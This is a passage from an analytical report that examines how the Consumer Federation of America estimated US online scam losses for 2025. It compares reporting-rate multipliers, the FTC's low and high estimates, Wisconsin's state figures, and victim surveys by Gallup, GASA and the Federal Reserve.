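The economist Keith Anderson found much lower reporting rates in an analysis of three Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Only 2.6% of victims had complained to a government agency and 2.3% to a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. Applied to the $20.9 billion in reported losses, the 2.6% rate would mean total losses of about $800 billion in 2025. But the frauds in those surveys were small. The median loss in 2017 was $100, and three quarters of victims had lost $250 or less, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*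 (2025). Few people would write to a federal agency about $100, so these rates are a poor guide to how often people report losses as large as $118,500, the average for an investment scam complaint to IC3.

CFA also cites higher reporting rates, which would lower the estimate. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center poll of US adults, 26% of those who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. Using that rate would reduce the 2025 estimate to $80 billion. CFA argues that Pew's figure may overstate reporting because it covers only people who lost money. That objection fails because the estimate is of money lost, and people who lost none add nothing to it. BJS also counted only people who had lost money.

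Pew's poll is more than seven years newer than the BJS survey and, unlike that survey, is about online scams. CFA called Pew's poll nationally representative in March, but the July update describes the BJS survey as the most recent nationally representative measure of fraud reporting.

| Reporting rate | What it measures | Multiplier | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Victims who told a government agency (Anderson) | 38 | $803 billion |
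| 10% | Victims who told IC3 (Gregory's lower figure) | 10 | $209 billion |
| 12% | Victims who told IC3 (Gregory's upper figure) | 8.3 | $174 billion |
| 14% | Victims who told police (BJS) | 7.1 | $149 billion |
| 20% | CFA's own test of a higher rate | 5 | $104 billion |
| 26% | People who lost money online and told police (Pew) | 3.8 | $80 billion |
| 45% | Money lost by victims who told police (BJS) | 2.2 | $47 billion |

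The 20% row follows a test in the March edition, where CFA recalculated its 2024 estimate using reporting rates of 10% and 20%. This gave $166 billion and $83 billion, and CFA said its chosen rate of 14% fell within "this credible range". By that standard, its estimate of $119 billion was not the lowest credible figure. CFA also quotes a Stanford Center on Longevity review in which fraud reporting rates were generally between 20% and 50%. It set those rates aside because they concern older people, although older people account for more of IC3's reported losses than any other age group.

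CFA's own evidence doesn't support its claim that $148 billion is a minimum. CFA is right that its multiplier is smaller than many others in use, and the true losses may well be higher than $148 billion. But they may also be much lower, as Gallup's survey-based estimate of about $68 billion suggests. The evidence supports only a much lower minimum, somewhere above the $20.9 billion that victims reported.

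### The FTC's range

The FTC faces the same problem but publishes both a low and a high estimate, which differ only in their assumptions about large losses.

The rates come from a study by the FTC economist Devesh Raval. Raval took nine companies that the FTC had pursued for fraud, obtained lists of affected customers from the case records, and checked how many of those customers appeared in the FTC's complaint database. The share who had complained was 2.0% in cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it compares known victims with actual complaints instead of relying on people's memory. It also confirms that people who lose more are more likely to complain. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the database, though only 13%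 of the people who reported a loss lost that much.

For the high estimate, the Federal Trade Commission assumes that people with very large losses report no more often than those in Raval's costlier cases, at 6.7%. For the low estimate, it assumes that every person who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. The calculation for all ages in 2024 looks like this:

| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
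|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 and over | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion (100% reported) | $176 billion (6.7% reported) |
| FTC's total | $12.7 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

(The rows come from dividing the FTC's rounded figures, so the last column adds up to slightly less than the FTC's total.)

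The two estimates differ by $165 billion, entirely because they assume different reporting rates for people who lost $10,000 or more. Nobody has measured that rate. The FTC calls its low estimate "very conservative", and it must be too low, since some people who lose that much tell no one. The high estimate assumes that someone who lost a retirement fund is no more likely to report it than someone who lost a few thousand dollars. That seems unlikely, because reporting rose with the size of the loss in both Raval's cases and the BJS survey.

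The FTC's range is equivalent to multipliers from about 2.5 to 15. CFA presents the fact that its multiplier of 7.1 is within this range as support, but the range is so wide that almost any seriously proposed multiplier would fit. The low end is more informative, because the FTC's cautious estimate for 2024 was about a quarter of what CFA called a floor. The FTC's total leaves out most of the business losses in IC3's data, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

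The FTC estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, compared with $2.4 billion in reported losses. The estimates are higher partly because they include unreported fraud and partly because they start from a larger total of reported losses. Many complaints don't include an age, and the FTC assumed that older people filed the same share of these complaints as of those that do. It also included some complaints from IC3. Based on the FTC's age shares, the reported losses it attributed to older adults came to about $5.3 billion before adjusting for underreporting, more than twice the published figure.

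The FTC repeated its estimate for 2025 in an October 2026 report. Older adults had reported losing $3 billion, and the high estimate was $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The low estimate is $13.5 billion in Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (2026) but $13.3 billion in Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). CFA's figure for the same age group is $55 billion, again between the low and high estimates.

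Large losses make up an even greater share of the total among older victims than in the population as a whole. In 2025, 6% of older victims reported losing $100,000 or more, and those 6,769 people accounted for 70% of the age group's reported losses, according to Inland News Today. The estimate for millions of people therefore depends on how many others lost similar amounts without reporting it. In a passage that Novak quotes, the FTC acknowledges that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

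### Why the multiplier adds no evidence of growth

CFA used the same multiplier in both years, so the 25.8% rise in its estimate of true losses only reflects the rise in reported losses. If scammers had stolen twice as much but the losses reported to IC3 had stayed the same, the estimate would not have changed.

To measure growth, CFA would need a reporting rate for each year, and small changes in that rate make a large difference to the result. Suppose the rate was 14% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. The formula then gives losses of $119 billion and $130 billion, a rise of 10%. With a 2025 rate of 17.6%, losses would not have grown, and with a rate of 12%, they would have grown by 47%. A shift of three or four percentage points is about the size of the sampling error in the BJS survey, so a new survey of the same size might not detect it.

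The same applies to every line of CFA's tables, including the $6.3 billion for AI. CFA's estimate of losses to government impersonators rose 97% because the losses reported to IC3 rose 97%. If CFA had started from the FTC's complaints and used the same 14% and the same multiplier, its estimate would have risen 17%.

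## How the Wisconsin figure was made

CFA applied the national multiplier to every state, so the Wisconsin estimate has the same weaknesses as the national one. It also depends on how IC3 assigns complaints to states, which makes the year-to-year change harder to interpret than the total.

### From 16,680 complaints to $543 per household

In 2025, IC3 received 16,680 complaints from people who gave Wisconsin as their state, and they reported losing $194,227,722. The Consumer Federation of America multiplied that by 7.1:

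$194,227,722 × 7.1 = $1,379,016,826

Wisconsin had an estimated 5,972,787 residents in July 2025 and, according to a 2024 Census Bureau survey, 2,535,198 households. Dividing the state's estimated losses by these numbers gives $230.88 per resident and $543.95 per household. CFA dropped the cents instead of rounding, and published $230 and $543.

Only about $77 of the $543 comes from reported losses. The rest, more than $460, is CFA's allowance for unreported losses. The average in the Public News Service story is the estimated total divided by the number of households in the state. It could easily be mistaken for a typical household's loss, but most households probably lost nothing. Even if every complaint had come from a different household, only one household in 152 would have filed one. Some of the money also belonged to companies.

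### Five ways to calculate the increase

Reported losses in Wisconsin were $169,942,495 in 2024, according to the FBI's report for that year, so they rose 14.3% in 2025. The estimate should have risen by exactly the same percentage, because CFA says it used the same method for both years. But it divided by 14% in March and multiplied by 7.1 in July, and it published the 2024 figure for Wisconsin only as "$1.2B". Depending on which figures a reader compares, the increase is anywhere from 12.7% to 16.7%:

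| Figures compared | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $169.9 million | $194.2 million | 14.3% |
| Estimates as CFA calculated them | $1.214 billion | $1.379 billion | 13.6% |
| Rounded 2024 estimate, exact 2025 estimate | $1.2 billion | $1.379 billion | 14.9% |
| Both estimates rounded | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | 16.7% |
| CFA's estimates per resident | $204 | $230 | 12.7% |

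The news story's "nearly 15%" matches the third row and probably came from that comparison. The best figure is 14.3%, since it involves no rounding and no change of method.

### Wisconsin against the rest of the country

Wisconsin has the 21st largest population of any state but ranks 26th in estimated losses. CFA's estimate for Wisconsin is $543 per household, little more than half the national figure of $1,009. Only Iowa, Mississippi, Kentucky and Louisiana have lower estimates per household. The FBI ranks Wisconsin 45th in reported losses per 100,000 people among the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico.

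The main reason is Wisconsin's small average loss. The state ranks 19th on the same list by complaint rate, but its average reported loss was about $11,600, against $20,699 for all IC3 complaints. Much of the difference comes from cryptocurrency. About 18% of complaints mention it both in Wisconsin and nationally, but the average loss in those complaints is about $28,300 in Wisconsin and $62,600 nationally.

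Wisconsin's losses grew more slowly in 2025 than those of most states, although the story called the increase a "spike". Only Illinois, New Mexico, New Hampshire and Nevada had smaller increases, while losses fell in Wyoming and Washington, D.C. The number of complaints in Wisconsin did spike, rising 73%, from 9,619 to 16,680. Complaints grew faster only in South Dakota and New Hampshire. Wisconsin's average loss per complaint fell by a third, from about $17,700 to $11,600.

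Wisconsin had many more complaints but only slightly more money lost. As with investment scams nationally, either scammers reached more people but took less from each, or more people with small losses filed complaints.

People aged 60 and over reported losing $92.0 million, or 47% of the state total, compared with 37% nationally. Their reported losses rose 82% from $50.5 million in 2024. Reported losses among everyone else, including people who gave no age, fell 14%, from $119.4 million to $102.2 million, so the state total rose by $24.3 million.

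Most of the growth in losses reported by older Wisconsin residents came from a rise in complaints, from 1,785 to 3,014. Their average loss per complaint rose only slightly, from about $28,300 to $30,500. The age data are incomplete, so part of the increase may only mean that more older people gave their age.

### Losses that belong to no state

Wisconsin's 14.3% looks modest beside the national increase of 26%, but the two figures don't cover the same complaints. The national total includes complaints from abroad and from people who gave no state. Adding up the FBI's state tables for both years shows how much difference this makes:

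| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Losses in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. | $13.6 billion | $18.9 billion | +39% |
| All other losses | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | −34% |
| All complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Complaints from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. | 692,810 | 915,490 | +32% |

The state totals left out about 18% of reported losses in 2024 but only about 10% in 2025. Wisconsin's growth should therefore be compared with the 39% growth in the state totals rather than the 26% growth in all reported losses, which puts the state much further behind the rest of the country.

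The shift has two possible explanations. Losses reported from abroad may have fallen, in which case the state figures are comparable between years and CFA's national increase of 25.8% understates how fast reported losses grew among Americans. Or IC3 may have matched more American complaints to a state in 2025 than in 2024, which would make every state's growth look too high. If IC3 had matched the same share of losses to states in 2024 as in 2025, and Wisconsin's total had risen in proportion, the state's 2024 losses would have been about $188 million and the increase about 3%.

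The complaint counts support the first explanation. The FBI lists 102,692 complaints from the United Kingdom in 2024 and only 4,106 in 2025. Excluding these, about 91% of complaints came from a US state or Washington, D.C. in both years, so people don't appear to have become more likely to give their state. But the FBI doesn't explain the drop in British complaints or say how much money they involved. Some may also have come from Americans whose country IC3 recorded incorrectly. A state's growth figure for 2024 to 2025 could therefore be around ten percentage points too high, though it probably isn't.

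In its March edition, the Consumer Federation of America described the missing losses as "multi-state, cross-jurisdictional, or unassigned" and concluded that its state estimates were conservative. The FBI gives a simpler explanation, which is that its state tables cover complaints in which the person provided a state. For 2025, complaints from other countries account for almost $1.6 billion of the missing $2.0 billion, and complaints from Puerto Rico and other US territories account for about $50 million. That leaves roughly $350 million that could belong to the states, and Wisconsin's proportional share would be less than $4 million.

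The same gap accounts for the difference between CFA's national average of $1,009 per household and the $1,117 average based on its full $148.2 billion estimate. The lower figure is a better measure for American households because it excludes complaints from abroad.

### How a few cases can move a state total

In Washington, D.C., reported losses fell from $291.5 million in 2024 to $97.4 million in 2025. That $194 million drop is as large as all the losses reported in Wisconsin in 2025. CFA's estimate for the city fell with it, from $2,965 to $996 per resident.

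The most likely explanation for the fall in the city's reported losses is that one or a few enormous cryptocurrency thefts inflated the 2024 total. Online crime there is very unlikely to have fallen by two thirds while reported losses rose almost everywhere else. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $262.6 million of the city's losses in 2024. People aged 60 and over filed only 267 complaints that year but reported losing $251.5 million, an average of more than $940,000. The next year, the same age group filed 382 complaints and reported losing $10.1 million.

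By dividing by 14%, CFA in effect assumed that for every dollar in those 267 complaints, older residents had lost another six dollars unreported. This added about $1.5 billion to the estimate for a city of around 700,000 people.

Wyoming had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its reported losses rose by nearly $30 million in 2024 to $43.5 million, of which $21 million came from data breaches, according to *FBI*, a story in the local newspaper News Letter Journal. The state ranked third in the country for losses per person that year. In 2025 its losses fell by 41% and it dropped to 28th.

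Complaints and losses can move in opposite directions. Indiana's complaints more than doubled in 2024, from 11,097 to 23,659, while losses fell from $162.2 million to $125.1 million, according to Axios' *Internet crime claims more victims but less cash in Indiana* (2025). In 2025, Indiana's complaints fell by 12% while its losses rose by 86%, and Alaska's complaints fell by more than half while its losses rose by 52%.

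Wisconsin is large enough to avoid swings as extreme as those in Washington, D.C., but a single case could still change its growth rate noticeably. In April 2025, according to the FBI, a city government in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to business email compromise. A $6 million loss like that in Wisconsin would have raised the state's increase from 14.3% to 17.8%. It would also have added about $43 million to CFA's estimate, or $17 for every household, even though the victim was a city government.

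The state tables can also contain errors. For Oregon, the FBI lists $545.9 million in losses from complaints that mention cryptocurrency but only $193.2 million in losses of all kinds. At least one figure must be wrong, since the first is supposed to be part of the second. CFA used the lower one, which gives an estimate of $1.4 billion for Oregon. If the cryptocurrency figure is correct, CFA's method would give at least $3.9 billion. Wisconsin's figures don't contradict each other, since its cryptocurrency losses were $87.4 million, or 45% of the total.

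### No reporting rate for Wisconsin

Nobody has measured what share of scam victims in Wisconsin report to the authorities, or what share of their losses gets reported. The 14% comes from a national survey that gives no results by state. In Appendix A of the March edition, CFA calls the use of one rate for every state a "necessary methodological simplification" and acknowledges that awareness of fraud, police resources and attitudes to reporting may differ by region.

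Elsewhere in the same edition, CFA suggests that reporting rates do differ between states. It says that pride in independence adds to underreporting in mostly rural states, and that Colorado residents may report less because they are confident that they won't fall for scams. CFA offers no data for either idea. But if it is right about rural states, a single national reporting rate will make their losses look too small compared with other states' losses.

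The choice of rate matters much more than any of the rounding. These are the results for Wisconsin with the two rates that CFA tested nationally, and with the share of money, rather than victims, that the same national survey implies:

| Assumed reporting rate | Wisconsin losses in 2025 | Per household |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of victims | $1.94 billion | $766 |
| 14% of victims (CFA's choice) | $1.39 billion | $547 |
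| 20% of victims | $971 million | $383 |
| 45% of money lost | $432 million | $170 |

(The 14% row differs slightly from CFA's published figures because of rounding.)

State rankings are just as uncertain. CFA applies the same multiplier to every state, so its ranking by estimated losses is the same as the FBI's ranking by reported losses. Wisconsin's low position could mean that residents lose less than other Americans, or that those who lose a lot are less likely to file a complaint.

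### Other evidence from Wisconsin

The state's Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection (DATCP) keeps its own record of complaints. It received 11,374 written complaints in 2024, according to its *Wisconsin's Top 10 Consumer Complaints of 2024* (2025), and it reported an overall increase for 2025 in *Wisconsin Consumers' Top Complaints of 2025* (2026). This increase is weak evidence of a rise in scams, because most of the leading categories have little to do with them. DATCP's *Top Ten Consumer Complaints* lists landlord-tenant disputes first in 2025, with 2,620 complaints, and home improvement third.

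The category closest to scams is telemarketing, which includes phishing and impersonation as well as robocalls and Do Not Call violations. Complaints in this category fell 15%, from 1,513 in 2024 to 1,283 in 2025. Daily Dodge's *DATCP Share Top Complaints of 2024* gives the 2024 figure, and Seehafer News, a local outlet, also reported the decline. This is only weak evidence against a rise in losses. Someone who lost savings on a fake trading platform found through social media would have little reason to file a telemarketing complaint, and the agency's category counts don't measure how much money people lost.

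FTC data offer a better check on the size of the losses. Wisconsin consumers reported losing more than $106 million in 2024, according to Insight on Business' *Wisconsinites lost over $106M to scams in 2024, FTC reports*. That is well below the $169.9 million reported to IC3 that year, though IC3's figure includes business losses. Applying CFA's multiplier to the FTC's figure would give about $750 million for 2024 instead of $1.2 billion. Because the FTC figure covers only 2024, it can't show whether losses rose in 2025.

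The FTC's median loss in Wisconsin was $357, so most people who lost money evidently lost fairly little. The FTC received 30,287 reports from the state, about three times as many as IC3 did, although the article's list of common complaints includes problems with credit bureaus, which aren't necessarily fraud. Many Wisconsin residents evidently report problems to the FTC without filing with IC3.

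## What surveys of victims find

A survey can estimate scam losses without using any complaints. Researchers ask a representative sample of adults whether they lost money to a scam in the past year and how much, then scale the answers up to the whole population:

total losses = share of adults who lost money × average loss × number of adults

Surveys of victims don't need a reporting rate, the weakest part of CFA's estimate, because people who never told the authorities may still tell a pollster. But the results depend heavily on what counts as a scam and on a few respondents with very large losses.

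### Three recent surveys

Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults by web and mail for the Stop Scams Alliance between January 8 and February 18, 2026. It drew them from a panel that it recruits at random, mostly by phone. It announced the results in *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) on June 30, four weeks before CFA's update, and trade publications were still covering them in late July.

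The full report, Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), defines a scam as being deceived into losing money. Identity theft and card fraud count only if someone personally tricked the victim. Gallup asked respondents whether they or anyone else in their household had been "deceived by a scammer into losing money or providing access to a financial account" during 2025. Those who said yes described only the household's most costly scam and gave the amount originally lost, even if they later got it back. Gallup left out cases in which nobody lost money.

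About 6% of adults said they had been the victim themselves, and another 4% said it was someone else in the household. Gallup based its total on the first group only:

5.8% × 267,241,508 adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion

The survey's margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points applies only to percentages of the whole sample. The dollar total is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion, because the average loss is based on only about 300 people, whose losses varied enormously. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) gives a median loss of $500 across all the scams in the survey, with 56% costing $500 or less. Gallup doesn't mention capping large losses. It calls its total a minimum because it left out second scams in the same household and scams against children.

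Just as CFA had a use for a high number, some of Gallup's funders may prefer a low one. They include banks, AT&T and Meta, which CFA has sued. The American Bankers Association's foundation is another, but that didn't stop the association's own magazine from getting the main result badly wrong. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026) reported that more than two in three adults had been scammed, over ten times Gallup's figure. (Two thirds is the share who called scams a major threat.)

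The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit whose members include technology and financial companies, reached a similar total by a different route. Its research agency questioned 2,500 American adults online between February 26 and March 14, 2025, so the answers cover roughly the 12 months to March 2025. Of these, 558 said they had lost money. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025) gives the calculation:

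558 ÷ 2,500 × 267,081,433 adults × $1,086.70 = $64.8 billion

GASA asked respondents how much money they had lost to scams in the past 12 months, including any they recovered. Its list of scams is broader than Gallup's and includes identity theft, such as someone using the respondent's credit card without consent. GASA also removed at least the top 2% of the reported amounts. Its notes on method don't include a margin of error.

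The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks about fraud in its yearly survey of household finances. *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) covers the latest round, conducted in October 2025 with 12,934 respondents from a randomly recruited online panel. The Federal Reserve asked them whether they had personally experienced "fraud or scams involving your money" in the past year. About 16% reported credit card fraud and 8% some other kind. The dollar estimates cover only the second group, because card companies usually bear the losses from credit card fraud.

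The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026) puts the total for that group at $100 billion, of which victims recovered $44 billion and permanently lost $56 billion. People who had experienced more than one fraud described only the most recent. The question also covers theft without deception, such as a stranger emptying a bank account, and 41% of cases involved a debit card. The total therefore covers more than scam losses.

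Gallup's $68 billion and GASA's $64.8 billion are close mostly by coincidence. GASA found almost four times as many victims as Gallup (60 million against 15 million), with an average loss a quarter as large. At least one of the surveys must be badly wrong about how many people lose money, unless their different definitions explain much of the gap. The Federal Reserve's figures are closer to Gallup's. About 65% of its 8% lost money, or roughly 5% of adults, even with a broader definition. Gallup and the Federal Reserve both used randomly recruited panels, whereas GASA used an online research panel with quotas for age, gender and region. Quotas make a sample resemble the population on those three traits, but they can't ensure that its members are scammed as often as other people or answer as carefully.

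### How one answer can add billions

In a sample of 5,000 that represents 267 million adults, each respondent stands for 53,400 people. If one respondent reports losing $1 million, the estimated national total rises by about $53 billion. A respondent who types $50,000 instead of $5,000 adds $2.4 billion. In the smaller GASA sample, a single reported loss of $1 million would have added $107 billion, more than GASA's entire estimate.

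One respondent to the Federal Reserve's survey reported losing $5 million. Each respondent represents about 20,500 adults on average, so that answer alone would add about $102 billion, more than the published total of $100 billion. The Federal Reserve left the answer out of its tables on the size of losses, but doesn't say whether it also left it out of the total.

In an appendix that lists the answers to every question, the Federal Reserve gives a mean loss of $23,100, based on 672 people. If 5.2% of adults lost that much on average, the total would be about $318 billion. One respondent's answer of $5 million may account for most of this. Removing it would lower the total to $100 billion if that respondent represented about 44,000 adults. That is roughly twice as many as the average respondent represents, which is quite possible because surveys give more weight to people from groups that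 are hard to reach.

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that a survey sample can represent the population well and still represent losses badly, because a tiny share of people suffer most of the losses. In some cybercrime surveys, as few as one or two answers supplied most of the total. Mistakes also don't cancel out as they might in an election poll, where a wrong answer favoring one party can offset one favoring another. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so an exaggerated loss can raise the average by far more than an understated one can lower it.

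Survey totals can also be too low, because very large losses are so rare that many samples miss them altogether. Suppose 50,000 Americans lost $300,000 each in 2025, or $15 billion in all. A survey of Gallup's size would include about one of them on average. More than a third of such surveys would include none and miss the entire $15 billion, while a survey that happened to include two would count about $31 billion. The example is plausible, since more than 12,000 people aged 60 and over reported losses above $100,000 to IC3.

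Removing the largest answers, as GASA did, protects against typing errors and invented losses but also discards real ones. If losses in the population are anywhere near as concentrated as in the FTC's complaint database, where losses of $10,000 or more make up 93% of the money, GASA's average leaves out much of the money lost. Gallup's approach of keeping large answers and publishing a confidence interval is better, although the interval can't account for kinds of loss that nobody in the sample had.

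### Memory, shame and mistaken answers

Surveys also rely on people remembering what happened and being willing to report it. Gallup's respondents had to recall events up to 13 months old and place them in the right calendar year. People often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, which would lead some respondents to report 2024 scams as having happened in 2025.

Victims can also get the amount wrong. GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 article about its methods, says some victims confuse promised profits with actual losses. This matters most for investment scams. Someone who put $20,000 into a fake trading platform and saw a balance of $200,000 may feel that they lost $200,000.

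Shame makes surveys undercount victims. GASA says embarrassment keeps many victims silent, and Gallup hoped anonymity would encourage them to speak. But surveys also can't count victims who don't know they were scammed. Most of the people the FBI contacted through Operation Level Up didn't know they were being scammed, and they would presumably have told Gallup that nobody had deceived them.

Because most people are not scammed in a given year, a small rate of mistaken answers can add many false victims to a survey. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 adults lost money. If 2% of the other 960 wrongly say they did, that adds about 19 false victims, and the measured rate is about 6% instead of 4%. Nearly half of the real victims would have to not report their losses in the survey to cancel that out.

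GASA's experience suggests that mistaken answers are a serious problem. For 2026 it rewrote its questions to separate encountering a scam, interacting with the scammer and losing money. It also asked people with larger losses to confirm the amount, and removed losses greater than a year's household income unless the respondent could explain them. *Scams Surge Across the U.S* (2026) reports that only 9% of the 3,110 US adults in the new survey lost money or personal data. A year earlier, 22% said they had lost money. Across the 42 markets that GASA surveys, the share fell from 23% to 9%.

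The share of people who fall victim to scams can't plausibly have dropped by more than half in a year, so most of the drop must come from the new method. GASA calls this method more conservative and more reliable. If it is, the 22% behind GASA's $64.8 billion estimate was much too high. The average loss may have been too low, but there is no way to tell how far the two errors offset each other. GASA's announcement of the 2026 US results gives no new total for losses.

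### What the IPX1031 calculation is worth

The survey total closest to CFA's own estimate comes from the 2024 IPX1031 poll:

30% of adults × 267 million adults × $1,600 = $128 billion

Gallup and GASA used the same formula, which gives a meaningful answer only if the 30% and the $1,600 describe the same people over the same 12 months. If the 30% includes people who dealt with a scammer but lost nothing, and the $1,600 is an average among only those who lost money, the total is too high.

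In GASA's 2025 survey, 70% of American adults said they had been scammed in the past 12 months, according to *Scams Total $64 Billion in Losses and Impact 7 in 10 Americans* (2025), a press release from Iris Powered by Generali, which sponsored the US edition. But GASA counted scams whether or not they succeeded, and only 22% of adults lost money. Multiplying the average loss by 70% instead of 22% would have raised the estimate of total losses from $64.8 billion to $203 billion.

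U.S. News' *Nearly Half of Americans Receive Scam Messages Every Day* (2026), based on a poll of 1,252 adults, gives an average loss of $1,917, close to IPX1031's figure. It counted victims over three years, so multiplying its share of victims by that average would not give losses for one year. The median loss was only $250, so the average again depends on a few large answers.

IPX1031's 30% for a single year is also very hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that 24% of adults had been scammed at any time in their adult lives. Other polls get results similar to IPX1031's. *Surge in scams and cyber exposure reshapes consumer risk landscape* (Bolivar, 2026) reported in April 2026 that 26% of adults in another Iris survey had fallen victim in the past 12 months. Two months later, GASA and Iris jointly published the figure of 9%. Many respondents evidently take "falling victim" to mean something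 looser than losing money.

Replacing the 30% victim rate with Gallup's 6% and keeping the $1,600 average gives $26 billion. The IPX1031 calculation therefore provides almost no support for CFA's estimate, because it depends on a victim rate that the better surveys contradict.

### Do the surveys support CFA's estimate?

The totals below differ in what they cover and how researchers produced them. The survey figures are losses before victims recovered any money, except where noted in the table.

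| Source | Period | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to IC3 | 2025 | All online crime, people and businesses | $20.9 billion |
| Federal Reserve, after recoveries | Year to October 2025 | Fraud against adults, except credit card fraud | $56 billion |
| GASA | Year to March 2025 | Scams and identity theft against adults, largest losses removed | $64.8 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | Scams against adults, online or not, one per household | $68 billion ($33–114 billion) |
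| Federal Reserve, before recoveries | Year to October 2025 | Fraud against adults, except credit card fraud | $100 billion |
| CFA, scams only | 2025 | Online scams, people and businesses | $125.6 billion |
| CFA's calculation from IPX1031 | Past year, 2024 poll | Scams against adults | $128 billion |
| CFA, full estimate | 2025 | All online crime, people and businesses | $148.2 billion |

Comparing Gallup's $68 billion with CFA's full $148.2 billion is unfair to CFA, because Gallup didn't ask about crimes such as data breaches and ransomware. CFA's scams-only figure of $125.6 billion is a better match, although it still includes about $21.6 billion for business email compromise. Without that, CFA's estimate is about $104 billion, which is about 50% higher than Gallup's central figure but within Gallup's confidence interval.

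Reported losses from online scams other than business email compromise came to about $14.6 billion in 2025. Gallup's total is 4.6 times that, and its interval gives multipliers from about 2.3 to 7.8. CFA's multiplier of 7.1 is near the top of that range. The true multiplier could be higher still if Gallup's sample missed the largest losses, or if second scams in the same household add substantially to the total. It could be lower because Gallup included offline scams, which may never be reported to IC3.

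Gallup and the Federal Reserve also asked whether victims had gone to the police, the same question that produced CFA's 14% figure. Victims contacted state or local police in 18% of the scams in Gallup's survey. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 20% of people who experienced fraud told the police or another law enforcement agency. Both surveys are eight years newer than the one CFA used. With these rates, CFA's formula would give $104 billion to $116 billion for all online crime, before adjusting for large losses being reported more often.

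Gallup also found that victims were more likely to report larger losses. The share of scams reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement was 3% for losses under $125, 11% for losses of $125 to $1,999, and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. The overall rate was 13%, close to CFA's 14%, but it is again a share of scams, not of money. The FTC's $15.9 billion in reported losses equals 23% of Gallup's total, although victims reported only 10% of scams to the FTC.

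Gallup found that victims reported only 7% of scams to federal law enforcement, which includes IC3. That could support a larger multiplier, but 7% of Gallup's 15 million victims would be about a million people, more than twice the number of fraud complaints IC3 received. Some respondents may have contacted another federal agency or misremembered whom they told. Also, only 59 people in the survey said that they or someone in their household had reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement.

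CFA is right that surveys find far larger losses than victims report to the FBI, but the surveys don't confirm its total. In its March press release, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites GASA's 2025 survey as evidence that most scams start on social media. That survey's loss estimate is little more than half of the $119 billion CFA announced. Gallup's later survey, the best of the group, suggests that CFA's scams-only estimate is possible but probably too high.

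### Is the number of victims growing?

Repeated surveys can help show whether scam losses are rising or falling, which neither complaints nor CFA's fixed multiplier can do. If researchers ask the same questions every year, a change in people's willingness to complain shouldn't affect the results. The United States has little such data, because the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran its fraud survey only once and Gallup's is new.

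GASA publishes results every year, but they can't be used for this purpose because its method changed. In the headline of its 2026 announcement, GASA says that losses "continue to rise", even though the reported share of Americans who lost money fell sharply. The share who encountered a scam rose from 77% to 82%. That increase might reflect more attempts or the new questions, and it doesn't show that more attempts succeeded.

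Britain has a longer record from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large government survey that has asked about fraud every year for about a decade and includes incidents that victims never reported. It estimated about 4.2 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, up 31% from 3.2 million the year before. The previous year's estimate had fallen by about a tenth. Fraud can therefore rise sharply even when victims are no more likely to report it, but a single year's rise may partly reverse an earlier fall. The British figures count incidents, not money, and many of those incidents involve the misuse of bank and card accounts without anyone deceiving the victim.

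For the United States, the best evidence is the Federal Reserve's survey, which first asked about fraud in 2024. The earlier results are in the Federal Reserve's *Banking and Credit*:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who experienced fraud other than credit card fraud | 8% | 8% |
| Adults who experienced credit card fraud | 17% | 16% |
| Median loss, before recoveries | $500 | $500 |
| A quarter of victims lost at least | $2,000 | $1,800 |
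| Total, before recoveries | $84 billion | $100 billion |
| Total, after recoveries | $63 billion | $56 billion |

(The last four rows leave out credit card fraud.)

The share of adults who experienced fraud didn't rise in the Federal Reserve's survey. If it had grown as fast as complaints to IC3, which rose 17% in 2025, it would have rounded to at least 9%. Rounding and sampling error could hide a smaller increase. The typical loss didn't grow either. The survey's total losses are weak evidence for CFA's 25.8%, because they rose 19% before recoveries but fell 11% after recoveries, and both totals depend on the few very large losses that surveys measure worst.

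These results suggest that much of the growth in complaints came from victims becoming more likely to report. They provide much less evidence about the growth in money lost. In IC3's data, about 40% of the national increase came from investment scams against people aged 60 and over, and a survey of 13,000 adults would include very few of those victims. Their losses could have doubled without visibly changing the Federal Reserve's percentages.

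## Complaints that mention AI

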